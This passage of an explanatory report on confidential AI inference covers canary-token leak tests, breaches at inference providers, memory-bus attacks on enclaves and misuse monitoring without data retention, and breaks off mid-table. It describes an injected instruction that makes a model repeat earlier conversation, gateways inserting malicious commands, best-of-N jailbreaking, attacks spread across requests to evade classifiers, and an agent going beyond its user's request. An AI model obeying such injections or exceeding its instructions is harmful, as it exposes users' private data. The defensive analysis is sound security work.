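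With several GPUs, most of the remaining loss comes from encrypting the traffic between them. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the throughput. Longer answers also reduce the loss, because reading the prompt causes much more of this traffic than writing each token. With a 1,024-token note on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14% for a 256-token letter, 10% for 512 tokens and 1% for 2,048. These are single measurements with an error of about two percentage points, but even for the shortest letter the slowdown was far smaller than the eightfold slowdown in *SpliTEE*.

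Chrapek and colleagues found that generating tokens with Llama 2 7B, a small model, cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on a protected CPU when few requests arrived at once. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests, or with longer prompts. A small clinic running a small model might not need a GPU or a split between enclaves.

### When is splitting worth it?

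For most hospitals that can get a confidential GPU, running the whole model in one protected environment is the better choice. It is faster than the split designs, hides both the note and the letter, and doesn't depend on masks that may leak. The remaining difficulty is that both parties have to approve the program.

Petridish suits an AI company that refuses to show anyone its serving software, provided the answers reveal little. Masking makes sense when the company's GPUs have no confidential mode and the company runs them itself, since both masking designs leave the weights unprotected on the GPU.

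Of the two masking designs, *SpliTEE* protects prompts more convincingly, but its tests only go up to 4 billion parameters. Its enclave also has to store the weights and a large supply of masks, which would be difficult for models as large as those AI companies usually keep secret. Talaria's tests go up to 70 billion parameters, but someone would first have to fix its masks.

The honest-but-curious assumption is another reason for caution, because Petridish assumes that no one sends malicious queries and the masking designs assume that the GPU returns correct results.

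Slalom has a defence against wrong results, known as Freivalds' algorithm. To check whether Y really equals XW, the enclave picks a random vector r and tests whether

Yr = X(Wr)

This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong Y is very unlikely to pass. *SpliTEE* leaves the check out because it assumes the GPU is honest. The check is also designed for exact whole-number arithmetic, which *SpliTEE* avoids to keep its answers accurate. Talaria's virtual machine doesn't have W, so it can't calculate Wr itself.

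With the split designs, the hospital doesn't have to inspect the code on the AI company's side, but it has to trust that code to follow the rules. A single enclave depends less on that trust, because attestation would reveal a change to the program.

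## Who has still been able to read plaintext in practice?

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services to find out who was reading them. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (19 November 2026). Hackers, resellers and at least one AI company's own systems had used information from the prompts, even when Dragos had asked for zero data retention.

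### The canary campaign

Each prompt carried canary tokens, which are fake secrets that nobody has an honest reason to use. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists AWS keys, host names, web addresses and passwords that existed nowhere else. The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts, and anyone who used one must have got it from a prompt. Because each prompt had its own tokens, the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked, which service had handled it and when.

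This method misses anyone who reads a prompt and ignores the bait, so the results are a minimum. It also can't always distinguish a person from a machine. An attempt to log in with a stolen key is hard to explain innocently, but a visit to a web address in the bait might come from an automatic security scanner that opens every address it finds.

The most serious finding that Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* is that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host models. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows. They got a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours, and then searched for more credentials and tried to add their own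 users to the accounts. The same companies were processing real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

Two hundred keys from two million prompts is one key per 10,000 prompts, but this rate doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. A hospital using an affected provider during one of those windows would probably have exposed every note it sent.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, according to *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026). The attackers must therefore have copied those requests as they arrived, so an enclave around the model alone would not have protected those keys.

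*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net, 2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price. A reseller who switches on request logging can read and keep customers' prompts without breaking in. The ones Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, who tried the planted passwords on Dragos's test servers one at a time.

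Dragos also found that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was even higher, about two-thirds, for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. In the tests, large US providers also opened addresses after a request.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax says it has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed and has deleted the stored addresses. It says it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opened addresses.

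This may have been a badly designed security feature rather than spying, but it could still harm a hospital. Some links to shared files work for anyone who has them, so someone who can read a log of web addresses may be able to open patient records.

Two of the three thefts also included requests marked for zero data retention. Constantin quotes Moore as saying, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Such an attacker can copy requests as they arrive and doesn't need the provider to store them.

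### Which providers did OpenRouter disconnect?

OpenRouter is an aggregator that passes requests from one interface to many model providers. On 22 November it announced its response to the Dragos findings in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection for one model). It withdrew the status from some endpoints because the researchers had flagged them, and from others as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected.

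OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Andrew Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, and cites a social media post by Jordan Nanos, an analyst at SemiAnalysis.

The three removed providers may not be the three that attackers broke into, because OpenRouter also acted against providers for failing to follow their data policies. OpenRouter links to incident notices from Phala and from two companies not on Miller's list, Together and Novita. Together's notice covers prompts that leaked in June and July, and Novita's covers requests to MiniMax models. Atlas Cloud, which also resells MiniMax models, has told customers who used three of those models to treat any secrets they sent as exposed and revoke them.

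OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. An endpoint that lost its zero-retention status must pass validation to get it back.

### Three services that used TEEs

Phala sells only inference protected by TEEs, so its removal could mean that the hardware failed. Miller, who has audited such services as a volunteer, examines Phala and two other cases from the same month. The table summarises what went wrong.

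| Service | Who gained access, or could have | Assumption that failed | Did the TEE hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | An attacker who had also broken into its monitoring dashboard | Live servers always use the TEE's protection | The server was bypassing it |
| NEAR AI | An attacker who ran code on an inference server | The approved program has no exploitable flaw | The hardware held, but the attacker's code ran inside |
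| Venice | Venice's staff, or anyone who broke into its servers | Only the user can choose the key that encrypts the answer | Yes, but it could encrypt the answer for the wrong reader |

#### Phala

Phala publishes its software and uses attestation to support its promise of zero data retention. But according to Miller, the server the attacker reached was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into systems outside the TEE, which Phala's incident report, cited by Miller, identifies as the monitoring dashboard.

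Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. This seems right, but a customer can't benefit from a protection the provider has left off. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported a similar problem, in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in development mode.

Phala published a preliminary report before the detailed one. The incident lost the company most of its traffic, which came from OpenRouter. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month up to 11 November, then stopped completely.

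A hospital that checked attestation itself and rejected debug and bypass modes might have noticed the problem before sending a note. A customer who reaches a provider through an aggregator is in a weaker position. Dragos says that every company along such a route can see the whole prompt and answer, so the customer has to trust the aggregator with the plaintext and rely on it to check the provider's servers.

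#### NEAR AI

Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran code on NEAR AI's server by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the open-source model-serving program running inside the TEE. Miller explains that SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's weights that can also run code hidden in the data it receives. An administrator's password is supposed to protect this function, but NEAR AI had not set one in its configuration. The only remaining barrier was the company's own proxy, which filtered incoming requests, but it also had a flaw, and the attacker got a request past it.

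NEAR AI (2026) says in its incident report of 9 November that the attacker then moved from that server into other parts of its infrastructure. The attacker downloaded names, email addresses and some billing details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product. They also took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. Those agents were on an older system outside the TEE, so the TEE could not have protected them.

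NEAR AI says that on 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on the inference server, which the TEE was supposed to protect, including requests in confidential mode. It doesn't say the attacker read them, and it found no indication that anyone had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat product. The company closed the attacker's access, fixed the flaw, replaced the affected credentials and restored the service. It also revoked two customers' access keys, which had been exposed in logs.

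A user's prompts were exposed to an attacker because the attacker's code was running where the program decrypts them. Miller describes this as a case in which the TEE worked, which is true of the hardware, since nobody read the protected memory from outside. Checking attestation would not necessarily have warned the user, because NEAR AI had approved the vulnerable program and the attacker's code arrived after start-up.

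The same break-in would have put an AI company's weights at risk if the server had been running a secret model. A model owner who sends weights to someone else's enclave therefore has as much reason as the hospital to care about a missing password.

#### Venice

Venice resells access to models that run on other companies' protected machines. It advertises end-to-end encryption, so it should be unable to read the customer messages it passes on. KTibow, a security researcher, found that the encryption doesn't fully prevent Venice from reading them.

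The weakness concerns the reply key R, with which the enclave encrypts its answer. R should travel inside the encrypted message, as E_k(note, R). In the format Venice uses, it travels beside the message, where anyone who handles the request can change it:

E_k(note), R

Miller cites Venice's developer documentation to show that its server rewrites this part of every request. A dishonest employee, or someone who had broken into the server, could substitute a different key, R′. The enclave would then return E_R′(letter), which that person could read.

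Prompts are also at risk. In a post on 25 November, KTibow said that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat everything earlier in the conversation. It would then include the hospital's note in an answer encrypted with the wrong key. Li and colleagues considered a similar injected instruction as a possible attack on their own design, Petridish.

KTibow reported a weakness but no theft of plaintext. During such an attack, the enclave would still run its approved program correctly, and its attestation would be genuine. The fault is in the message format, which NEAR AI designed and Phala kept as an older option. The hospital could avoid it by using client software that puts the reply key inside the encrypted message, if the enclave's program supports this.

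### Where readable data escapes

In the Phala and Venice cases, the weak point was partly or wholly outside the enclave. A common example is a gateway, which sits between an application and one or more model providers. It normally needs plaintext unless the client has encrypted the prompt for an enclave further along.

Risky Bulletin reports that a study of gateways that route requests between AI models found 28 malicious ones. Of these, 17 used AWS keys that the researchers had planted, and nine inserted malicious commands into the answers. A hospital using such a gateway could have its discharge letters altered as well as its notes stolen.

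Attackers can also compromise an honest company's gateway. Microsoft (2026) presents the compromise of a gateway running LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, as a case study in attacks on AI infrastructure. Users may not know which companies handle their prompts. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a breach at the inference provider Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber, which all have customers of their own.

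Engineers need logs and monitoring tools to keep a service running, but these also create security risks. MiniMax's logs contained users' web addresses, NEAR AI's contained customers' access keys, and Phala's dashboard gave an attacker an entry point.

Sometimes the model owner deliberately reads prompts through its ordinary access, without any security failure. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these chats can include sensitive personal information.

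#### What one provider can see

Even when an enclave works perfectly, the provider learns something about each request. Tinfoil, which runs models in enclaves, lists this information in unusual detail in its *Security and Privacy FAQ*. The table gives the main items.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Account and billing records, network addresses, packet timing, amounts of data, the model used, the time of each request, and the number of tokens in and out |
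| Tinfoil's infrastructure providers, such as AWS and Cloudflare | Network addresses, packet timing, amounts of data, and the fact that somebody is using Tinfoil |
| Exa, a search company | Search queries and the addresses of pages to retrieve |
| context.dev, a page-retrieval company | The addresses of pages to retrieve |
| Apple, when a user opens a map in Tinfoil's chat product | The map location and the user's network address |

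The chat product also reports which conversations its automatic safeguards have flagged, but not their contents. Tinfoil says it can't see prompts, answers, uploaded files or error records that contain them.

Billing data can reveal information about patients without the provider decrypting any notes. If the hospital gives each ward its own account and sends one request per discharge letter, the provider could count the patients leaving each ward and see when they left. It could also guess which cases were complicated, because their notes and letters would be longer.

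Tinfoil pads its answers as it sends them, so that a network observer can't work out the length of each piece of text. This should help against the attack by Weiss and colleagues, which reconstructed answers from the sizes of encrypted packets. But the padding doesn't hide the total token count from Tinfoil, which records it for billing. If a provider rounded each count up to the next thousand, answers of 610 and 940 tokens would look the same, but the bills would be less exact.

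A court could also demand these records. Tinfoil says it might have to hand over account, billing and usage data, along with encrypted chat backups that it can't decrypt. In a lawsuit, the other side could therefore learn when and how much the hospital had used the service, while the hospital's notes could stay secret.

Tool calls, such as a search for drug interactions, leak data more directly because the outside company receives part of the prompt as readable text. Tinfoil doesn't pass on the customer's account or network address, but a query about a rare condition could still identify a patient.

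Tinfoil has zero-data-retention agreements with its search and page-retrieval providers, but it acknowledges that these are contractual promises, not hardware protection. It also offers a filter that removes personal details from search queries. Customers who connect their own software have to switch the filter on for each request. The filter may miss some details and doesn't cover web addresses. A hospital that can't accept this risk should leave web search off, as Tinfoil also recommends.

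### How well did the volunteer auditors do?

Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Phala all publish code so that outsiders can check what their enclaves do. Volunteers do much of the checking. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encryption, a 2025 review by the security firm zkSecurity of dstack, which underlies all three. Miller also knows of no private-inference provider that pays outsiders for reporting flaws in this software.

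An auditor starts by collecting the attestation evidence and the matching source code. The auditor is looking for anything the machine's operator could change without changing the attestation, such as which program runs or which addresses it can reach.

The volunteers came close to preventing the NEAR AI break-in. teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests away from them. But it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy, and the attacker needed both. teemoon later acknowledged this on its incident page.

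A missing password on an administrative function is worth fixing even if nobody has found a way to exploit it. The password was still missing in November, about three months after teemoon first reported it. teemoon's reviews are public, so an attacker could have read the warning. Phillips's report about Phala also came before a break-in. In both cases an outsider had seen at least part of the problem, and a faster response from the company might have prevented the harm.

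Nobody gave a warning in the Venice case. Since March, volunteers had reviewed the affected code four times without noticing the flaw that KTibow found. Miller did one of those reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who had built a program to encrypt requests to Venice, did two.

If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that all four would miss it would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

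But the reviews were probably not independent in this sense. Enclave auditors tend to check whether the program matches its source and whether the operator can tamper with it. Venice's flaw could pass both checks because the program did what its source code specified. A fifth reviewer with the same checklist might well have missed it too, but one who first asked who could change each part of a message would have had a better chance of finding it.

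So "open source" and "audited" are weak reasons for the hospital to approve a build. It should find out what the auditors examined, whether anyone checked the message format and the gateway as well as the enclave, and what the provider did about the findings. If a review reports an unprotected administrative function, the hospital can keep that build off its approved list until the provider fixes it. The hospital may also need to pay for a review, since volunteers are free to choose what they examine.

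The hospital could also run its own canary tests, as Dragos advises developers to do. It could send notes about invented patients, include a login for an empty account, and treat any attempt to use that login as a sign of a leak. The test would cover the whole route, including gateways and logs that a review of the enclave's code would leave out. It wouldn't detect someone who copied the notes but never tried the login.

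## What if the adversary owns the hardware, or two parties collude?

The infrastructure operator can open the server and attach a device to its memory, which a review of the enclave's code won't detect. The operator can also keep the machine for months, choose its firmware and restart it after every failed attempt. The AI company and the hospital can reach the machine only over a network, so they would have to find a flaw in its software.

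### Physical attacks on server processors

Companies that relied on TEEs used to argue that physical attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Earlier research put the cost at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment built for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. The equipment includes a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the server's motherboard. Three other recent attacks also use such a board.

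| Attack | Year | Equipment | Protection affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted a key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Extracted secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on AMD |
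| DDRop | 2026 | Low-cost, no figure given | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Interfered with protected machines and forged TDX attestations |

KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), describes a device that somebody could install in minutes. An operator has that physical access and also controls the server's software, which the attacker needs too, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

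A stolen attestation key can do more damage than one leaked note. Chuang and colleagues used one to sign attestations for programs that had no hardware protection at all. They also passed NVIDIA's check without breaking the GPU, by presenting evidence from a GPU in a different computer. A fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that a genuine GPU has just answered, not that the GPU is in the same server.

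An attacker with such a key could satisfy every hardware check in the hospital's policy by forging a statement that contains an approved measurement, the hospital's random number and the attacker's own public key. If the attacker could also intercept the connection, the hospital would encrypt its note for the attacker. A similar forgery could get the AI company's KMS to release the weight key, and the attacker would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights. Unless the policy specifies particular chips, the stolen key could come from any machine of an accepted type, even one outside the cloud company.

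Intel and AMD don't promise protection against these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls them out of scope and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to how server processors encrypt memory, and Intel says it can't change that by updating existing chips.

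AMD sometimes fixes attacks it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists firmware updates against another physical attack, which could let an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor.

#### Attacks that leave the case closed

An operator may not need to open the server to attack it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations.

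Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, also used only software to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first processor generation with SEV-SNP. The chip derives a signing key for each firmware version from this secret. In simplified form, it calculates

k₂₅₅ = root secret, k₂₅₄ = H(k₂₅₅), k₂₅₃ = H(k₂₅₄), …

and firmware version 10 gets a key based on k₁₀. Someone who breaks version 10 can calculate k₉ but not k₁₁, because nobody can run the hash backwards. Someone who has the root secret can calculate every key, and can therefore sign an attestation for firmware that the machine isn't running. The hospital's minimum firmware version then offers no protection.

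AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts with a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware has blocked this first step since 2021. But an operator can reinstall older firmware, extract the secret and sign as the newer version. The hospital and the AI company would be safer refusing any attestation from this processor generation.

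### Who would take the risk?

The price of the equipment no longer deters anyone who wants a valuable secret. An attack pays when

G > C + pL

where G is the secret's value to the attacker, C is the cost of the attack, p is the chance of discovery and L is what the attacker would lose if discovered. Suppose a model's weights are worth $10 million to a company that would lose $100 million in a scandal. With C at $1,000, the attack pays unless the chance of discovery is at least about 10%.

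**A customer with the servers in its own building** has the best opportunity to attack the hardware. The hospital's technicians could work on the machine for weeks without the AI company being able to watch them. Google's on-premises product shuts down after 30 minutes without contact, but a machine that could forge its attestation might keep passing the checks. The weights are the secret at risk, since the hospital already has its own notes.

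The new research undermines confidential computing most under this threat model. An AI company could reduce the risk by insisting on servers in an independent company's data centre, or by sending customers only models whose theft it could survive. Current server TEEs also do not meet RAND's requirement for protection against physical attacks.

**A large cloud company** has the same physical power but more to lose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. Several people would probably have to know about an attack, and any of them could report it. One dishonest technician is still a danger, because TEE.fail takes only about 15 minutes by the essay's estimate and could expose whatever the threat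 model hides from the cloud company.

An anonymous host risks very little by attacking its customers. If they discover the attack, it can close its account and return under another name. The same essay reports that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to afterwards. A hospital shouldn't send patient notes to an unknown host just because the host's attestation is valid.

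### Evidence of where a machine is

Ordinary attestation doesn't identify who has the server, so the hospital could also ask for proof that a company it trusts manages it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to provide that proof.

1. The company reads the processor's unique ID from evidence signed by the chip maker.
2. It signs a certificate containing that ID.
3. The hospital checks the machine's attestation as usual, then checks that its chip ID matches the one in the certificate.

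An attacker who has extracted a key from a server at home would fail the last check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the attacker's own chip, whose ID the cloud company never signed. The check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, and the design also covers AMD and Arm. The cloud company has to revoke its certificate for a server when it sells or scraps the machine, or the next owner could still use the certificate.

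Some chip makers and cloud companies offer similar evidence. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work much the same way but only for Intel processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use a special signing key. According to the Ritual employee's essay, attestations from Amazon and Microsoft already include the cloud company's own signature, but those from Google's ordinary TDX machines didn't when the essay appeared. The author could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre.

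If an operator can't or won't sign, the Proof of Cloud project uses human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a machine. This works for a few servers, but someone has to check every processor.

Location evidence may also help with a weakness in how clients connect to enclaves. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on an attack that redirects a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. Sakurai argues that checking which organisation manages the machine can reduce this risk.

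None of these certificates protects the hospital from the company that signs them. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. If the hospital runs the servers, its own certificate would do little to reassure the AI company, which suspects the hospital. A certificate from an independent data centre would be more useful.

### When two parties work together

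Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. Collusion between these parties can undo the separation. The table assumes that the hospital, the AI company and the cloud company each want to hide their secrets from the others.

| Who colludes | Secret at risk | What might reveal it |
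|---|---|---|
| Operator and model owner | Notes and letters | A canary login, a whistleblower or an unexpected build in a public log |
| Operator and data owner | Weights | A copy of the model appearing elsewhere, or unexplained key requests |
| Operator and chip maker | Both | A whistleblower, or a leaked secret turning up |
| Model owner and chip maker | Notes and letters | The same canary tests, or a chip that the operator doesn't recognise |
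| Data owner and chip maker | Weights, if they also have the encrypted file | A key request that doesn't match any machine the operator started |

#### The cloud company and the AI company

If the hospital hides its notes only from the cloud company, the AI company could give them to the cloud company, and attestation would not detect it.

The cloud company and the AI company can collude to read notes that the hospital hides from both. The cloud company can extract an attestation key from one of its own servers, and the AI company can send the hospital's requests to a machine that uses that key. A location certificate wouldn't expose this, because the cloud company would sign the certificate.

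The hospital's best technical check is probably the canary test, which doesn't rely on the attestation but works only if somebody tries the planted login. An independent relay like Apple's would make it harder for the companies to single out the hospital's requests, though they could still read any that reached the compromised machine. A company that both operates the machines and owns the model could carry out the same attack alone.

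#### The cloud company and the hospital

A hospital that colludes with the cloud company adds little to the attack on the weights, because the cloud company already has the server and the encrypted file and can attach a device. But the hospital can send chosen prompts and compare the answers with the observed traffic, which may help interpret leaked data.

The theft happens after the key release, so the AI company's KMS might record only a normal release to an approved machine. The company could give each site slightly different weights to trace a stolen copy, but this would identify the source only if the differences survived any later training by the thief.

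The AI company and the hospital have no reason to collude against the cloud company in this arrangement, because the cloud company has no secrets of its own to steal.

#### The chip maker

A dishonest chip maker that certified a fake processor would still need a partner, because it doesn't normally receive the hospital's messages or the encrypted weights. The cloud company has both, so the two could attack either the notes or the weights. The AI company could help the chip maker get the notes by routing them to the fake machine. If the servers were in the hospital's basement, the hospital would already have the encrypted weights and could help the chip maker get at their contents.

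Even when a system uses chips from two makers, an attacker may need to defeat only one of them. In TEE.fail, a stolen Intel key and evidence borrowed from a genuine NVIDIA GPU were enough. Using two makers protects the hospital better when it can confirm that both are vouching for the same machine.

The chip maker could also be a victim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker might change a component's source code at the supplier, or tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre. The approved measurements could then include the malicious code from the start. A later comparison with clean hardware or independently reviewed source code might expose it, but much of the source code is closed.

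### Legal orders

A government can force companies to cooperate when they wouldn't choose to. If it serves an order only on the cloud company, it can obtain encrypted messages, network addresses and the times of requests. If it serves one only on the AI company, and that company can't read the notes, it can obtain account and billing records. The AI company can also hand over its own weights, because it still has them.

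An order might also require the AI company to add a function that copies notes, but the hospital's software would reject the new build unless somebody approved it.

The Ritual employee's essay describes a harder case, in which a government serves orders on both the cloud company and the chip maker. If Intel or AMD keeps the root keys of its processors, the government could obtain the encrypted traffic and the means to impersonate an enclave. The essay calls this speculative and gives no examples.

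It also points out that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell its customer. They may not be enough to obtain signing keys or make a company change its firmware, but they show that a customer might never learn of an order. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential-computing firmware before moving to Apple, says the technology's purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

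Choosing a cloud company in another country helps only partly. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all US companies, so a French hospital using a French cloud would still depend on American chip makers.

Spreading the notes across several countries could make matters worse. If each of five operators had an independent 2% chance of exposing the notes in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

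Several operators are more useful for checking answers. The hospital could run the same prompt on each and investigate any differences, but each extra operator is another place where the notes could leak.

### Learning a model from its answers

A user can learn about a model from its answers, without breaking into anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a system for confidential models needs defences against attempts to extract the deployed model's weights and architecture. Memory encryption alone can't provide these defences, because the information leaves the enclave in the model's normal output.

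Some services return a score for each possible next word as well as the word the model chose. Those scores can reveal exact facts about the weights. Suppose a tiny model has three words, and its last layer calculates their scores from two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂:

s₁ = h₁, s₂ = h₂, s₃ = h₁ + h₂

For every prompt, s₃ equals s₁ + s₂. A user who sees the scores for several prompts can learn something about the last layer from this pattern. A real model has many more words and internal numbers, but its scores follow similar patterns. These patterns can reveal how many internal numbers feed the last layer and narrow down that layer's possible weights. They don't directly reveal the weights of earlier layers, and a service that returns only text hides the scores.

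The hospital could imitate the AI company's model without seeing its scores, by saving 100,000 pairs of notes and discharge letters and using them to train a smaller model of its own. That model might write discharge letters well enough for the hospital to cancel the contract, even though the hospital wouldn't have the AI company's weights.

A limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this. At 500 tokens per letter and four bytes per token, the 100,000 letters would total 0.2 GB. RAND's example limit for a one-terabyte model is 50 GB a year, or 250 times as much.

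Isolation still makes copying harder. A thief who can't take the weights has to collect the model's answers instead, which costs money and leaves usage records. The attested program can also withhold scores or limit requests, and a customer can't remove these restrictions without changing the measurement.

These limits have to allow normal work, though, and an imitator's requests may look like any other customer's. If the server is in the hospital's basement, the AI company may not see how many requests the model has answered unless the company's program reports the number. If a service hides prompts from the AI company, the company can count requests but can't read them to see whether someone is systematically copying the model.

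## Can a model owner police misuse without reading prompts?

If the AI company can't read the hospital's notes, it also can't see whether somebody is using the hospital's account to plan a cyberattack. The hospital is an unlikely attacker, but someone could steal its login, and an AI agent can go beyond what its user asked for. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in public about how much customer data a model owner has to keep, and who has to read it, to catch such misuse.

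### Why checking each request isn't enough

A safety classifier is a program that scores text for signs of misuse. It can check a request as it arrives without storing it, which is compatible with zero data retention. An attacker can get around it by spreading the work over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either question could come from the company's own technicians.

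Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and each question of this kind is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After n such questions from the same user, the odds of an attack are roughly

3ⁿ ÷ 100,000

After one question, the odds of misuse are 3 in 100,000, too low for any company to act on. The probability rises to about 37% after ten questions and 84% after twelve. This calculation assumes the questions are independent, which real ones aren't, but a monitor that retains nothing from earlier questions couldn't combine their evidence.

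Repetition can also be a sign of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

So the monitor has to store some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In the example above, it could keep only a running score for each user and delete the text. But the score wouldn't help anyone check whether an alarm was justified, and researchers who later discovered a new kind of attack couldn't search the deleted requests for it.

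### The 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, including those from customers who had zero data retention. The rule applies to every model Anthropic designates as a "Covered Model", and Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by late November. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

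Anthropic's staff can't normally open the retained text. If a classifier flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic can therefore still read the hospital's notes.

The rule also affected customers who used Claude through a cloud company. When Fable 5 launched on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS told customers to turn on a setting that shared their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which required human review. Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, argued that this ended Bedrock's role as a neutral intermediary between companies and model providers. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that regulated customers would have to amend their data-protection contracts because Anthropic now had access to their data.

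By early November the arrangement had changed. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the Fable traffic itself, doesn't share it with model providers, and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag. A hospital using Bedrock on these terms would hide its notes from the model provider but let AWS read any that were flagged. AWS says Bedrock operators have no access to customers' data, but lists this review as an exception.

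In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the retention requirement would be unpopular with customers and could damage its business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. It still considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt such a requirement.

### Two ways to leave the records with the customer

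OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement followed pushback from business customers. In both systems, software looks for patterns across many requests while the customer controls the stored text or the keys to it.

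The table draws on both companies' announcements, Anthropic's documentation, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
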